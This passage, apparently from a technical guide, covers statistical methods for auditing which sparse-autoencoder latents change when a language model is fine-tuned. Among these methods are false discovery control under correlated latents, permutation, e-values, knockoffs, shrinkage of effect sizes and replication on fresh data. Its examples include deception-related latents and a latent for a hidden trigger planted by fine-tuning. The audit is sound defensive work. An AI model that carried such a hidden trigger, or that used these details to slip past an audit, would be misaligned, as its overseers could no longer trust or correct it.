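Suppose an auditor tests only 400 latents, all unchanged and all near-duplicates of one another, so their p-values are practically the same. Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% reports all 400 if that shared p-value is at most 0.05, and none otherwise. The auditor therefore gets no false discoveries in 95% of scans and 400 in the other 5%. The FDR is exactly 5%, the level the procedure guarantees.

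The same thing can happen in a full dictionary. In an extreme version of the running example, the 200 changed latents are independent, but the 65,336 unchanged ones form 163 blocks of about 400 duplicates each. The table compares this case with one in which all latents are independent. Both cases use four times the original number of prompts and Benjamini-Hochberg at 10%.

| | Unchanged latents independent | Unchanged latents in 163 blocks |
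|---|---|---|
| False discovery rate | 10% | 10% |
| Average number of false discoveries | 22 | about 70 |
| Scans with no false discoveries | almost none | 86% |
| Scans with 400 or more | almost none | 14% |

When one block passes the cutoff, the list has about 400 false discoveries and 198 real ones. The procedure allows a larger p-value the more latents it reports, so the extra entries also loosen the cutoff and make it easier for a second block to pass.

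Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, found this pattern in biological data. They simulated 10,000 datasets, each with 10,000 correlated features and no real difference between two groups, and applied Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%. They also shuffled the labels in real measurements of DNA methylation, the chemical marks that help regulate genes. More than 95% of the datasets gave no discoveries, but some of the others gave thousands, up to 20% of the features. In measurements of metabolites (small molecules such as sugars), which are more strongly correlated, about 96% of the shuffled datasets gave no discoveries, but the worst ones gave false discoveries for around 85% of the features.

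Kanduri and colleagues warn that hundreds of findings can all be false. Auditors are especially likely to overlook this, because a shared theme among findings looks like confirmation. If a scan reports 300 latents and most of them concern deception, the 300 may carry little more evidence than one, because latents with a shared theme are the most likely to move together by chance.

### Permutation that preserves the correlations

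Westfall and Young's permutation method, from 1993, measures the effect of the correlations directly. For two models that processed the same prompts, it works as follows:

1. Calculate the test statistic of every latent, ignoring its sign.
2. Shuffle the two models' labels prompt by prompt, as in the no-change control, swapping all the latents on a prompt together.
3. Recalculate every statistic and write down only the largest.
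4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times. The cutoff is the value that the largest statistic exceeded in 5% of the rounds.
5. Report the latents above the cutoff. The auditor can then remove them and repeat the procedure on the rest, which lowers the cutoff slightly.

This controls the family-wise error rate. Because each swap moves whole prompts, near-duplicate latents stay near-duplicates in every round, and a block of 400 is barely more likely to produce the largest statistic than a single latent. In the dictionary of 163 blocks, the 65,536 tests are equivalent to 363 independent ones. The cutoff for z falls from Bonferroni's 4.9 to about 3.8. With four times the prompts, the scan finds about 193 of the real changes at the lower cutoff, compared with 149 at Bonferroni's.

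The method needs only about 1,000 rounds because it never calculates a tiny p-value for a single latent. It requires the models to be interchangeable if nothing has changed, so it tests for exact equality. To test against a minimum change τ, the auditor can instead subtract each latent's observed mean difference and bootstrap what is left. The auditor then compares (|difference| − τ) / standard error with the cutoff. This is safe because, for a latent whose true change is at most τ, that quantity can't exceed the latent's absolute sampling error divided by the standard error.

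Kanduri and colleagues compared a related resampling method for controlling the FDR with several standard corrections. Benjamini-Hochberg found the most real effects but often produced many false positives. Resampling and Benjamini-Yekutieli had this problem less often and less severely, and found a moderate number of real effects. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since about 60 of the roughly 160 datasets were included because Benjamini-Hochberg had already done badly on them.

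### Carlson's method for texts

Carlson's paper applies this kind of resampling to SAE latents. The aim is to help economists find out how texts from two groups differ without deciding in advance what to look for. An SAE trained on a Gemma model turns each text into a list of zeros and ones showing whether each latent fired anywhere in the text. The method then tests every latent for a difference between the groups.

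Carlson doesn't assume independence or positive dependence. The cutoff comes from a bootstrap that draws a random number ξᵢ from a normal distribution for each text i and calculates

(1/√n) × Σᵢ ξᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)

where xᵢ contains text i's contribution to the difference for every latent, x̄ is the average and n is the number of texts. All the latents of one text share the same ξᵢ, which preserves their correlations. Instead of the largest result in each round, Carlson usually records the fifth largest. This limits the probability of five or more false discoveries to 5%, so the auditor accepts up to four.

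One dataset came from an experiment on US households' beliefs about inflation. Some participants read an expert's explanation that blamed pent-up demand after the pandemic, and everyone explained inflation in their own words the next day. Carlson's method found 162 differences, using 758 texts and 5,420 latents. One latent, for words like "consumer" and "demand", rose by almost as much as the original researchers' hand-coded measure of the same idea.

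| Procedure at 5% | Differences found |
|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 97 |
| Bootstrap, no false discoveries allowed | 106 |
| Bootstrap, up to four allowed | 162 |

Accounting for the correlations added only nine discoveries to Bonferroni's 97. In a smaller experiment with newspaper articles, it added none to Bonferroni's three. Real dictionaries therefore seem to be much less redundant than the one with 163 blocks, at least in how latents respond to short texts. The gain may also be larger than these counts show, because in simulations the bootstrap was too cautious for rare latents, whose statistics have thinner tails than the normal distribution it assumes.

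Most of the improvement came from tolerating a few errors. With 95% confidence, at most four of the 162 discoveries (2.5%) are false. Carlson also shows how to turn this into a limit on the false discovery proportion. If the researcher accepts a proportion of up to 10%, they can add the next 13 latents to the list, because even if all 13 were false, at most 17 of the 175 discoveries would be false, which is still below 10%. An auditor worried about the occasional scan with hundreds of false discoveries should prefer this guarantee to FDR control, since it limits how often a bad list occurs.

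However, the allowance of four applies to latents rather than concepts, so one false concept can exceed it if the dictionary has split that concept into five latents. Carlson reduces the problem by merging latents with identical published descriptions before testing. After testing, the paper groups similar descriptions and shows one latent from each group, which makes the results easier to read but doesn't change the number of tests.

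The theory behind the method applies to large samples and small allowances, so simulations are an important check on how it performs elsewhere. The method made too many errors in only one simulated setting, with 150 texts and no false discoveries allowed. The email experiment had 138 texts, so its 46 discoveries under that rule are less reliable than the paper's other results. Carlson also suggests checking the allowance with randomly assigned placebo groups. An auditor who does so should run hundreds of placebo assignments, because Kanduri and colleagues' results suggest that most will produce few false discoveries even when a few produce very many.

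### Testing clusters of latents

If several latents represent one concept, the auditor can test the concept once:

1. Group the latents by how similarly they respond to text that the scan won't use.
2. Combine the p-values in each cluster into one.
3. Apply Benjamini-Hochberg to the clusters.

The Simes test suits the second step. For a cluster of n latents, it takes the smallest value of n × p₍ₖ₎ / k over all ranks k, where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value. If all 400 latents in a cluster have the same p-value, the result is that p-value, with no penalty for the number of latents. If one latent has a p-value of 0.00001 and the other 399 show no evidence of change, the result is about 0.004. Like Benjamini-Hochberg, the Simes test can be too lenient under negative dependence, though Chi and colleagues prove that this raises the false positive rate by only a limited amount.

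With the original number of prompts, clustering the 163 blocks would let Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% find about 158 of the 200 changes instead of 17, along with seven false clusters. Carlson's results suggest the gain for a real dictionary would be far smaller.

Geneticists already test this way when they look for DNA variants that affect a gene's activity. People inherit neighbouring variants together, so the tests for them are strongly correlated. According to Kanduri and colleagues, the usual approach corrects by permutation within each gene's neighbourhood and then applies a correction such as Benjamini-Hochberg across genes. They cite an evaluation that found this controlled the FDR better than pooling all the variants, which inflated it.

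A discovery then means that at least one latent in the cluster changed, but doesn't identify which. For many audits that claim is more defensible because, as Gerasimov and colleagues found, the region of activation space that latents cover is more repeatable than the individual latents. The auditor must also choose between combining p-values and averaging activations. If fine-tuning moves activity from one near-duplicate to another, combining p-values with the Simes test flags the cluster, but averaging activations doesn't. The FDR now applies to clusters rather than latents, and one false cluster may contain hundreds of latents.

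### E-values

An e-value is a number, zero or positive, whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It resembles the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis at fair odds. A payout of 1,000 dollars is strong evidence because the chance of winning that much on a fair bet is at most one in 1,000. A likelihood ratio is one example. For a latent, it might be the probability of the data if the latent's mean rose by some guessed amount, divided by the probability of the data if the mean stayed the same.

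Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, proposed a version of Benjamini-Hochberg for these numbers, called e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

e₍ₖ₎ ≥ m / (k × q)

and reports those k latents. It controls the FDR under any dependence, with no correction factor, and the proof is short. If the procedure reports R latents, each has an e-value of at least m/(Rq), so 1/R is at most q × e/m. The false discovery proportion is the sum of 1/R over the unchanged latents on the list, and therefore

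false discovery proportion ≤ (q/m) × (sum of the e-values of all unchanged latents)

Each of those e-values has an expected value of at most 1. If m₀ latents are unchanged, the FDR is at most q × m₀/m, the bound given in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (2022). Correlations don't affect the bound, because the expected value of a sum doesn't depend on them.

The evidence has to be very strong, though. At a level of 0.1, a lone discovery among 65,536 latents needs an e-value of 655,360. If 200 latents pass together, each needs about 3,277. An auditor who has only p-values can convert them to e-values, but under one standard conversion, e = 1/(2√p), a lone discovery needs a p-value of about 6 × 10⁻¹³. Bonferroni at the same level requires 1.5 × 10⁻⁶.

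Likelihood ratios do better. In the running example with four times the prompts, an auditor who guessed the size of the changes exactly would find about 177 of the 200, slightly fewer than with Benjamini-Yekutieli. With the original number of prompts, the auditor would find almost none. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes several refinements of e-BH, including one that "boosts" the e-values.

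E-values are more useful for their flexibility. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees*, point out that the average of several e-values for the same null hypothesis is also an e-value, however strongly they depend on one another. An auditor can therefore summarise a latent's activation in five different ways and average the resulting e-values. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference*, the auditor may also report any set of S latents whose e-values all exceed m/(Sq). The auditor can therefore filter the list of discoveries, which would invalidate a Benjamini-Hochberg list. To report only two alarming latents at a level of 0.1, the auditor needs an e-value above 327,680 for each.

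The guarantee covers only dependence between latents. If the auditor calculates each e-value as though tokens from the same prompt were independent, the e-value's expected value can be far above 1, and the FDR limit no longer holds.

### Knockoffs and the sentiment study

Knockoffs handle correlated latents by giving each one a decoy. A knockoff is an artificial copy that has the same correlations with the other latents as the original but carries no information of its own about the label. A statistical model then tries to predict the label from originals and copies together, and each latent gets a score:

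W = (weight on the original) − (weight on the copy)

with both weights taken as absolute values. For a latent with nothing to add, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of large negative scores therefore estimates the number of false discoveries among the large positive ones. The procedure picks the smallest threshold t for which

(1 + number of scores ≤ −t) / (number of scores ≥ t) ≤ q

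and reports every latent that scores at least t. At a level of 10%, it can't report fewer than ten latents, since the numerator is never below 1.

Enkhbayar applied this to Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with an SAE of 32,768 latents at layer 3. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, generated a copy of each, and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero. At an FDR of 10%, 129 latents passed the threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 latents scored −0.158 or lower.

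The paper's list of contributions describes the guarantee as "making no assumptions about feature independence or normality". The guarantee doesn't require independence, but it does require knowing the joint distribution of the latents, and the study generates the copies from a normal distribution, which the abstract calls a surrogate. SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The third-ranked discovery, latent 26371, is active on 5.2% of the sentences, and a normal distribution with its mean and spread would be negative at least 40% of the time. The originals and copies therefore aren't truly interchangeable, so the actual error rate could be above or below 10%. Repeating the analysis with simulated labels that depend on known latents would show how much this matters. The study also used a single random seed, and another set of random copies could give a different list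 of discoveries.

Near-duplicate latents cause a separate problem, which is that the method can lose power. The study's recipe uses the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix to limit how far any copy may differ from its original, and that eigenvalue approaches zero if two latents are nearly identical. One such pair can make all 512 copies so similar to their originals that the regression can't distinguish them.

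Selecting latents by average activation is valid because it ignores the labels, but it excludes 98% of the dictionary, including nearly all the latents that rarely activate, as Enkhbayar partly acknowledges. The study has to exclude some latents because estimating the covariance matrix from the sentences requires more sentences than latents. A safety auditor who made the same cut could discard the latent for a hidden trigger before running any tests.

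The study's weakest claim is that the unselected 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations. Knockoffs test whether a latent adds information about the label *given all the other latents*. If two latents track praise equally well, neither adds information once the other is known, and the method can leave both unselected. Of the 383 unselected latents, 203 had positive scores, slightly more than the half expected from noise, so a few may be weak signals. Enkhbayar also treats the most negative scores as a sign that those latents are misleading, but chance alone is expected to produce negative scores.

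The paper supports its selection with a classifier accuracy of 77.4%. It describes the classifier in one place as using only the selected latents and in another as using all 512 plus their copies. Either way, the 77.4% is the accuracy on the sentences used to fit the classifier.

### When the label is the model

Enkhbayar looks for latents related to sentiment, and Carlson looks for latents related to an experimental group. Neither study compares two models, and Enkhbayar leaves cross-model analysis to future work. An auditor could use the same methods with "original" and "fine-tuned" as the labels, but knockoffs would need several changes.

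The standard knockoff method assumes that observations are independent, but they come in matched pairs if both models process every prompt. The auditor could make them independent by assigning each prompt at random to one model. That would give up pairing, which can help as much as collecting ten times as much data.

The label is also much easier to predict than sentiment. If fine-tuning shifts 65,336 independent latents by an unimportant 0.01 standard deviations each, the best combination of them separates the two models by 0.01 × √65,336, or about 2.6 standard deviations, which is enough to identify the model correctly 90% of the time. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that any latent changed by an amount worth reporting. With enough data, knockoffs would select many latents with shifts this small, since their null hypothesis is also exact and sets no minimum change.

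Testing each latent given all the others helps with leakage, because a latent that only tracks a changed one adds no information. But it can also hide a real change if fine-tuning strengthens a concept that three near-identical latents represent. Each is then redundant given the other two, so the scan may report none of them. Grouping near-duplicates before making the copies would avoid this. Scanning the full dictionary would also require more than 65,536 independent prompts, unless the auditor had another way to estimate the covariance matrix.

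Carlson's approach needs less adaptation because it already tests each latent separately for a difference in means. For each prompt, the auditor can average each latent over tokens, take the difference between the two models, and use the bootstrap on these differences with a minimum change. The results support claims about the two checkpoints but not about a training recipe, because five or ten fine-tuning runs are too few for the bootstrap to estimate how 65,536 latents vary together.

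## Estimating how large each change is

After deciding which latents changed, an auditor usually wants to know how much each one changed. The measured differences overstate most of these changes. The auditor selects a latent when its measured change, which is the true change plus sampling error, exceeds a cutoff, and latents whose errors reduced the measured change are more likely to fall below the cutoff. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse.

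### How large the exaggeration is

Van Zwet and Cator (2020) prove in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the relative exaggeration depends only on the cutoff and on the true change divided by its standard error. It grows as the cutoff rises and as this ratio falls. A strict correction for multiple testing raises the cutoff, so it makes the winner's curse worse.

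In the running example with the original prompts, each of the 200 changed latents has a true change of 2.8 standard errors. The three or so that pass the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.9 have an average measured change of 5.3 standard errors, almost twice the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so for these latents it never includes the true change. With four times the prompts, the measured changes of the latents that pass are only 8% too large on average.

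Geneticists see the same effect when they scan the genome for DNA variants linked to a trait. *The projack* describes a psoriasis study that tested 480,000 variants in 2,750 people. When the researchers measured ten of the most significant variants again in 10,000 people, all ten had smaller effects. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner’s curse* reports on 100 random splits of a British health dataset. In the splits where they were significant, some variants had effects up to five times their average over all the splits. For variants with very strong evidence, the effects were inflated by less than 25%.

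The largest estimates in a ranked list tend to be too large even when the auditor applies no cutoff. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, distinguish selection bias, which comes from a cutoff, from ranking bias, which comes from sorting. Some corrections adjust each genetic variant using only its own estimate and the cutoff. These corrections ignore ranking bias and tended to perform poorly in the review's comparisons. Correcting for ranking bias requires the estimates for all the variants, including those that missed the cutoff.

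### The shrinkage formula

The basic correction multiplies each estimate by a factor between 0 and 1:

shrunken estimate = estimate × t² / (t² + s²)

Here s is the latent's standard error and t is the standard deviation of the true changes across latents. The formula assumes that the true changes follow a normal distribution centred on zero, called the prior. The result is a weighted average of the estimate and zero, with less weight on noisier estimates.

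When an auditor measures change as a ratio, the estimates are noisiest for rare latents. Suppose the auditor runs the models from before and after training on separate sets of 100,000 prompts each, counts the prompts on which a latent fires, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two counts. The standard error is about √(1/before + 1/after), where "before" and "after" are the two counts. The table compares two latents, with t = 0.1.

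| | Common latent | Rare latent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which it fires, before and after | 4,650 and 5,400 | 17 and 31 |
| Measured change | 0.15 (16% more often) | 0.6 (82% more often) |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Shrinkage factor | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| Shrunken change | 0.144 | 0.06 |

The rare latent appeared to have changed four times as much as the common one, but after shrinkage its estimated change is less than half as large. This estimate is still very uncertain. Under this prior, there is a 19% chance that the rare latent's true change is larger than 0.144.

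Van Zwet and Cator argue that shrinkage is needed to reduce bias when researchers focus on their largest results, although it is often thought to add bias in exchange for less noise. As the cutoff for large results rises, the bias of the raw estimates grows while that of the shrunken estimates vanishes, but this holds only if the prior is right.

### Moderated variances for a handful of runs

The standard error is also an estimate, and with three or four fine-tuning runs it is a poor one. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will by chance have almost the same value in every run. Their standard errors will be far too small, so they will look highly significant and shrinkage will barely reduce their estimated changes.

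Smyth (2004) addresses this in *Linear Models and Empirical Bayes Methods for Assessing Differential Expression*, which describes the method behind limma, a widely used genomics program. It pulls each gene's variance towards a typical value:

moderated variance = (d₀v₀ + dv) / (d₀ + d)

Here v is the gene's own variance and d is its degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of samples minus the number of averages estimated from them. The typical variance v₀ and its weight d₀ are estimated from all the genes together. If the genes' true variances are similar, d₀ is large and each gene's own variance gets little weight.

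One of Smyth's examples compares mutant and normal zebrafish using four measurements per gene, so d is 3. The estimates from the data were 0.0509 for v₀ and 4.17 for d₀. One gene had a variance of only about 0.003, which gave it a t-statistic of 39.1, the highest of the 30 genes listed. The formula raises its variance to (4.17 × 0.0509 + 3 × 0.003) / 7.17, or about 0.031, which lowers its t-statistic to 12.4 and its rank to 16th. The moderated ranking put both copies of the mutated gene first, followed by both copies of a gene it is known to affect. Ranking by the ordinary t-statistic or by the raw size of the difference did not produce this order.

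The moderated test also has d₀ + d degrees of freedom instead of d, which makes extreme results less likely by chance. If the latents supplied as much extra information as the zebrafish genes did, the difference needed to pass the Bonferroni threshold with five runs against five would fall from nearly nine standard deviations to about six. With three runs against three, it would fall from about 43 standard deviations to about 11, which is still very large.

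A single typical variance would fit latents poorly, because a latent's variance depends heavily on how often it fires. *edgeR v4* describes a version that pulls each gene's variance towards the typical value for genes of similar activity, with an option that protects against unusually variable genes. That option matters for an auditor because lowering the estimated variance of a latent that really differs a lot between runs would create false discoveries. Moderation doesn't alter the measured change, so the winner's curse remains.

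### Shrunken fold changes

In *Moderated estimation of fold change and dispersion for RNA-seq data with DESeq2*, Love, Huber and Anders (2014) apply shrinkage to the changes themselves. A fold change is the ratio of a gene's activity in two conditions, and DESeq2 works with its logarithm. In most datasets, the genes with the lowest counts show the largest fold changes because ratios of small counts are noisy.

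DESeq2's original procedure has three steps:

1. Estimate each gene's log fold change from its own data.
2. Choose a normal prior centred on zero, wide enough that 95% of it covers the same range as 95% of the measured changes.
3. Estimate every gene again, combining its data with the prior.

Love and colleagues tested this on two strains of mice by splitting the animals into two balanced halves. Only 21 of the 100 genes with the largest unshrunken changes in one half were also in the other half's top 100, compared with 81 when the changes were shrunken. Some of this improvement would occur even if the shrunken values were wrong, because shrinkage moves genes with high counts up the ranking, and these are largely the same genes in both halves. The test therefore shows that the ranking is stable, but not that the estimates are accurate.

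Bioconductor's *Standard workflow*, the current DESeq2 manual, gives an example from fruit flies. Shrinkage reduces the estimated change from 0.214 to 0.018 for a gene with an average count of 6, but only from 0.297 to 0.240 for one with an average count of 3,213. The p-values stay the same because shrinkage is now a separate step from testing. An auditor can therefore shrink the estimates without relying on DESeq2's tests, which can give many false positives in large samples.

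Shrunken estimates are unsuitable for showing that a latent has *not* changed by more than a given amount. The prior pulls every estimate towards zero, so part of the evidence for a small change would come from the prior rather than the data. DESeq2 requires unshrunken estimates for this test.

According to the manual, a normal prior can also shrink estimates too strongly. In the running example with four times the prompts, 99.7% of latents haven't changed and the rest have changed by 5.6 standard errors. A normal prior with the same spread has a t of 0.31 standard errors, so it would shrink a measured change of 5.6 to 0.5. DESeq2's wider prior, which includes the sampling noise, would still halve that change. The default is now a prior with heavier tails, which allows for a few large changes among many small ones.

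### Adaptive shrinkage and the sign of a change

Stephens (2016), in *False discovery rates*, estimates the shape of the prior as well as its width. The method, called adaptive shrinkage, assumes that the true changes have a single peak at zero, so that larger changes are rarer than smaller ones. In its simplest form, the prior is a mixture:

π₀ × (exactly zero) + π₁ × N(0, σ₁²) + … + π_K × N(0, σ_K²)

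The widths σ form a fixed grid from very narrow to very wide, and the method finds the proportions π that best fit all the estimates and their standard errors. In the example above, it could put 99.7% of latents at zero and the rest in a component 5.6 standard errors wide. A measured change of 5.6 standard errors would then shrink only to about 5.4.

The fitted prior gives a range of plausible values for each latent, which Stephens uses to calculate the local false sign rate, the probability of being wrong about the direction of a change when forced to call it a rise or a fall. Suppose a latent has a 95% probability of having fallen, a 3% probability of no change and a 2% probability of having risen. The best guess is a fall, and the local false sign rate is 5% because that guess is wrong if the latent rose or didn't change. The local FDR is only 3%, because it counts only "no change" as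 an error.

The local false sign rate suits model comparisons because few latents stay exactly the same after fine-tuning. It also depends less on π₀, which the data can't determine because thousands of tiny changes look the same as none. The rare latent in the table has a p-value just under 0.05, but its local false sign rate is 26% under the normal prior used there.

A low rate doesn't mean a change is important, because with enough data the direction of even a tiny change is practically certain. The auditor should also use the fitted prior to calculate the probability that the change exceeds the chosen minimum.

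Adaptive shrinkage works well when some measurements are precise and others are noisy. Stephens simulated a dataset in which half the estimates had a standard error of 1 and the other half had a standard error of 10. Including the noisy half made the precise results look less significant under standard FDR methods, but had little effect on them under adaptive shrinkage. The method assumes that tests are independent, and Stephens cautions that hidden confounders could cause it to report too many discoveries. It also needs reliable standard errors, which a handful of runs can't provide without something like limma's moderation.

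### Latents that are zero on most tokens

The approach of using all the latents to learn how much to trust each one also applies to activations, but the normal approximation often doesn't, because a latent may fire on only a few prompts.

A latent that never fires in either model has a measured difference of zero and a standard error of zero, which under the formula implies that the difference is known exactly. But a latent that doesn't fire on 1,000 independent prompts could still fire on up to 0.3% of such prompts. *edgeR v4* removes genes whose counts are too low to reach significance, which reduces the number of tests. An auditor who does the same should list the removed latents as untested.

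The auditor should also shrink the estimated changes in firing frequency and strength separately, since the average activation mixes the two. For frequency, methods for proportions are a better match than a normal approximation. *Fast effect size shrinkage software for beta-binomial models of allelic imbalance* extends fold-change shrinkage to beta-binomial models, which let the underlying proportion vary from sample to sample, much as a latent's firing rate varies from prompt to prompt. A rare latent may be active in both models on hardly any tokens, and its change in strength is then unknown, whatever the prior.

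Shrinkage doesn't remove dictionary bias, because a false change with a very small standard error survives almost intact.

### Separate priors for rare and common latents

Suppose a latent detects a hidden trigger, and it fires on 2 prompts before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. The log ratio is 2.3, with a standard error of about 0.74. With t = 0.1, the formula shrinks this tenfold rise to an estimated rise of 4%, so the latent no longer ranks near the top of the list.

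The evidence for this latent is limited. An exact test gives a p-value of 0.0001, and among 65,536 unchanged latents that each fired on 22 prompts in total, about eight would show a split at least this uneven. But a t of 0.1 comes mostly from common latents, and rare ones may change by larger ratios. Stephens raises the similar possibility that more variable genes also respond more strongly.

One remedy is to sort latents into groups by firing frequency and estimate a prior for each group. The auditor should use the frequency in both models combined, because sorting by the new model alone would group together latents that rose by luck. If the rare group had a t of 0.5, the tenfold rise would shrink to about a doubling. The rare latent in the table would end up at 0.44, well above the common latent's 0.144. Stephens offers a smoother alternative, which assumes that the typical size of a change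 grows with a power of its standard error and estimates that power from the data.

The drawback is that each prior is estimated from less information. Smyth explains that every gene helps to estimate the typical variance, but only the changed genes carry information about the spread of changes, and nobody knows which genes those are. In two of Smyth's three simulated settings, assuming that 1% of genes had changed, when 2% actually had, inflated the estimated variance of the changes by about 70%. Splitting the running example's 200 changed latents into groups would leave some groups with very few of them.

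The estimate of t is also unreliable for rare latents. With standard errors of 0.3, a true spread of 0.1 makes the measured changes only 5% more variable than they would be if nothing had changed. Standard errors that are 5% too small would have the same effect, and those in real scans are often off by more than that. An auditor can check for this by fitting the priors to a no-change control, where t should be close to zero in every group.

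A wider prior also lets more latents whose measured changes are large by chance return to the top of the list. Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, a paper on online experiments at Meta, that results selected for their size may be especially sensitive to the choice of prior. The auditor should therefore fix the groups in advance and report each important latent's estimated change under both a shared prior and separate priors for each group.

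Bootstrap corrections don't need a prior. *Winner's curse in rare variant analysis* describes one that repeats the whole scan on random resamples of the data. For each genetic variant that a resample flags, it compares the effect in that resample with the effect in the people left out. The difference indicates how much the scan exaggerates the effect. When scanning a model, this comparison would be very noisy for a latent that fires on only a few prompts.

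If the priors lead to different conclusions about a latent, collecting more prompts on which it is likely to fire will do more to resolve the difference than further modelling. Nine times as many firings would reduce the standard error for the rare latent in the table from 0.3 to 0.1. If the measured change stayed at 0.6, even the narrow prior would then give an estimate of 0.3, twice the common latent's change.

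## Confirming discoveries on fresh data and new training runs

In the running example, a Benjamini-Hochberg scan at 10% with about 2.6 times the original number of prompts reports an average of 178 latents, of which 160 have changed and 18 have not. The scan doesn't show which 18 are false. Fresh data can expose most of them, but only if the auditor didn't use those data to choose the latents.

### Circular analysis

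An analysis is circular if the auditor uses the same data to choose a finding and to measure it. In a model scan, this can happen when the auditor trains the dictionary, selects latents and estimates their changes on the same text. Training fits the dictionary to quirks of the text, selection favours latents that changed by luck on it, and the estimates include that luck. Training the dictionary is the least concerning of the three steps if it used billions of tokens, but is more concerning if the auditor used only a few thousand audit prompts.

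In *Selective inference in complex research*, Benjamini, Heller and Yekutieli (2009) simulated 400,000 effects and calculated an ordinary 95% confidence interval for each. The intervals contained the true value for about 95% of all the effects, but for only six of the 58 that the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure selected.

If there is no fresh data, the auditor can widen the confidence intervals instead. When R of m effects are selected, each gets an interval at level 1 − R × q/m, so that on average at most a share q of the reported intervals miss the true value. Benjamini and colleagues applied this to ten DNA variants linked to type 2 diabetes. For a variant in the gene FTO, the interval for the odds ratio (a measure of how much the variant raises the risk) widened from 1.12–1.22 to 1.05–1.30. If 178 of 65,536 latents were selected, the intervals would extend 3.8 standard errors either way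 instead of 1.96.

Testing how well a set of features predicts an outcome can also be circular if the test reuses the samples that were used to select the features. Rezapour (2026), in *Tool choice matters*, took genes that only edgeR or only DESeq2 had flagged and measured how well they separated infected or diseased samples from controls. One part of the study measured this on the same samples the programs had used to find the genes. Precision was often above 0.9 for both programs, which is unsurprising because the genes were chosen for differing between those samples. Rezapour also ran a harder test on separate datasets.

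### Separate text for each step

The way to avoid circularity is to divide the text before starting.

| Text | What the auditor does with it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary text | Trains the dictionary |
| Selection text | Runs the scan, tries layers and cutoffs, reads passages, and lists the candidates with the predicted direction of each change |
| Confirmation text | Tests and measures the listed candidates once |

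Each document, and each group of prompts written from the same template, has to go entirely into either the selection set or the confirmation set, because near-copies in both could make the same chance pattern appear twice. The auditor should record the list of candidates and the analysis code before running either model on the confirmation text. If the auditor adjusts the method after disappointing results, the confirmation text has become selection text, and the next attempt needs new prompts.

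The winner's curse returns if the report gives estimates only for the candidates that pass. In the running example, if confirmation uses as many prompts as selection, the real changes that pass a Bonferroni test of the 178 candidates look about 8% too large on average. Reporting the fresh estimates for all 178, including those that fail, avoids this.

### What a shorter list gains

A Bonferroni correction for 178 candidates uses a threshold of 0.05/178, or about 0.0003, instead of 0.05/65,536, or about 0.0000008. The cutoff for z falls from 4.9 to 3.6. The table shows how much this helps if the auditor has the same number of prompts for each stage, and what a single scan of all those prompts would find.

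| Analysis | Real changes reported |
|---|---|
| Select on half the prompts, confirm at 0.05/65,536 | about 50 |
| Select on half the prompts, confirm at 0.05/178 | 128 |
| One scan of all the prompts at 0.05/65,536 | 184 |

Confirming at the correct threshold more than doubles the yield, but the single scan's yield is higher still. In *Replicating genotype–phenotype associations*, the NCI-NHGRI Working Group on Replication in Association Studies (2007) warns geneticists against splitting one well-powered study into two less conclusive ones. The same warning applies to an auditor who has a fixed set of prompts and only wants a list of changed latents.

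Splitting is better for estimating the changes. Ordinary intervals from half the prompts are about a quarter narrower than the widened intervals from all of them. Splitting also lets the auditor select candidates in any way, including by reading passages and keeping the alarming ones. In a single scan, selecting that way would invalidate the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee. Prompts are usually easy to add, so an auditor seldom has to choose between splitting and scanning with all the original prompts. The confirmation prompts can target the candidates, for example with medical questions for a medical latent, which helps most with latents that rarely fire.

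If a few errors are acceptable, applying Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% to the 178 candidates confirms about 159 of the 160 real changes and about one false one. The procedure can use a lenient p-value cutoff because most of the candidates are real.

The shorter list helps even more with training runs, which are expensive. A permutation test needs at least eight suspect and eight harmless runs for 178 candidates, compared with 12 of each for the full dictionary. With five of each, an auditor who predicted the direction of every change can test up to 12 latents.

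### When a real change fails to replicate

A confirmation test can also miss real changes, and the winner's curse makes this risk easy to underestimate. With the original number of prompts, about three latents pass the full Bonferroni correction, with measured changes averaging 5.3 standard errors. Their true changes average only 2.8 standard errors, so each has about a 66% chance of passing a second test at 0.05/3, and there is a 28% chance that all three pass. An auditor who relied on the measured changes would expect all three to pass. The auditor should instead use shrunken estimates to choose the number of confirmation prompts.

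Palmer and Pe'er (2017), in *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability*, examined 332 genetic studies that had attempted replication. Most gave too little information to judge the replication rate. Findings in the rest replicated less often than expected, even after a correction for the winner's curse, partly because papers reported the largest sample used in the replication rather than the number of people measured for each variant. An audit report can mislead in the same way if it gives 1,000 confirmation prompts as the sample size for a latent that fired on only ten of them.

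### What each kind of replication rules out

Repeating a comparison on new prompts only tests whether the first set of prompts was unusual. The table lists five kinds of replication, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What the auditor renews | What success rules out | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of the same kind | Luck in the choice of prompts | Any bias that both sets share |
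| The text domain | A change confined to one kind of text | Dictionary bias |
| The dictionary, with a new seed | A latent peculiar to one dictionary | Bias in the training objective |
| The diffing method | An artefact of one objective, such as shrinkage | An accident of the training run |
| The fine-tuning run | An accident of the training run | Dictionary bias, if the method is the same |

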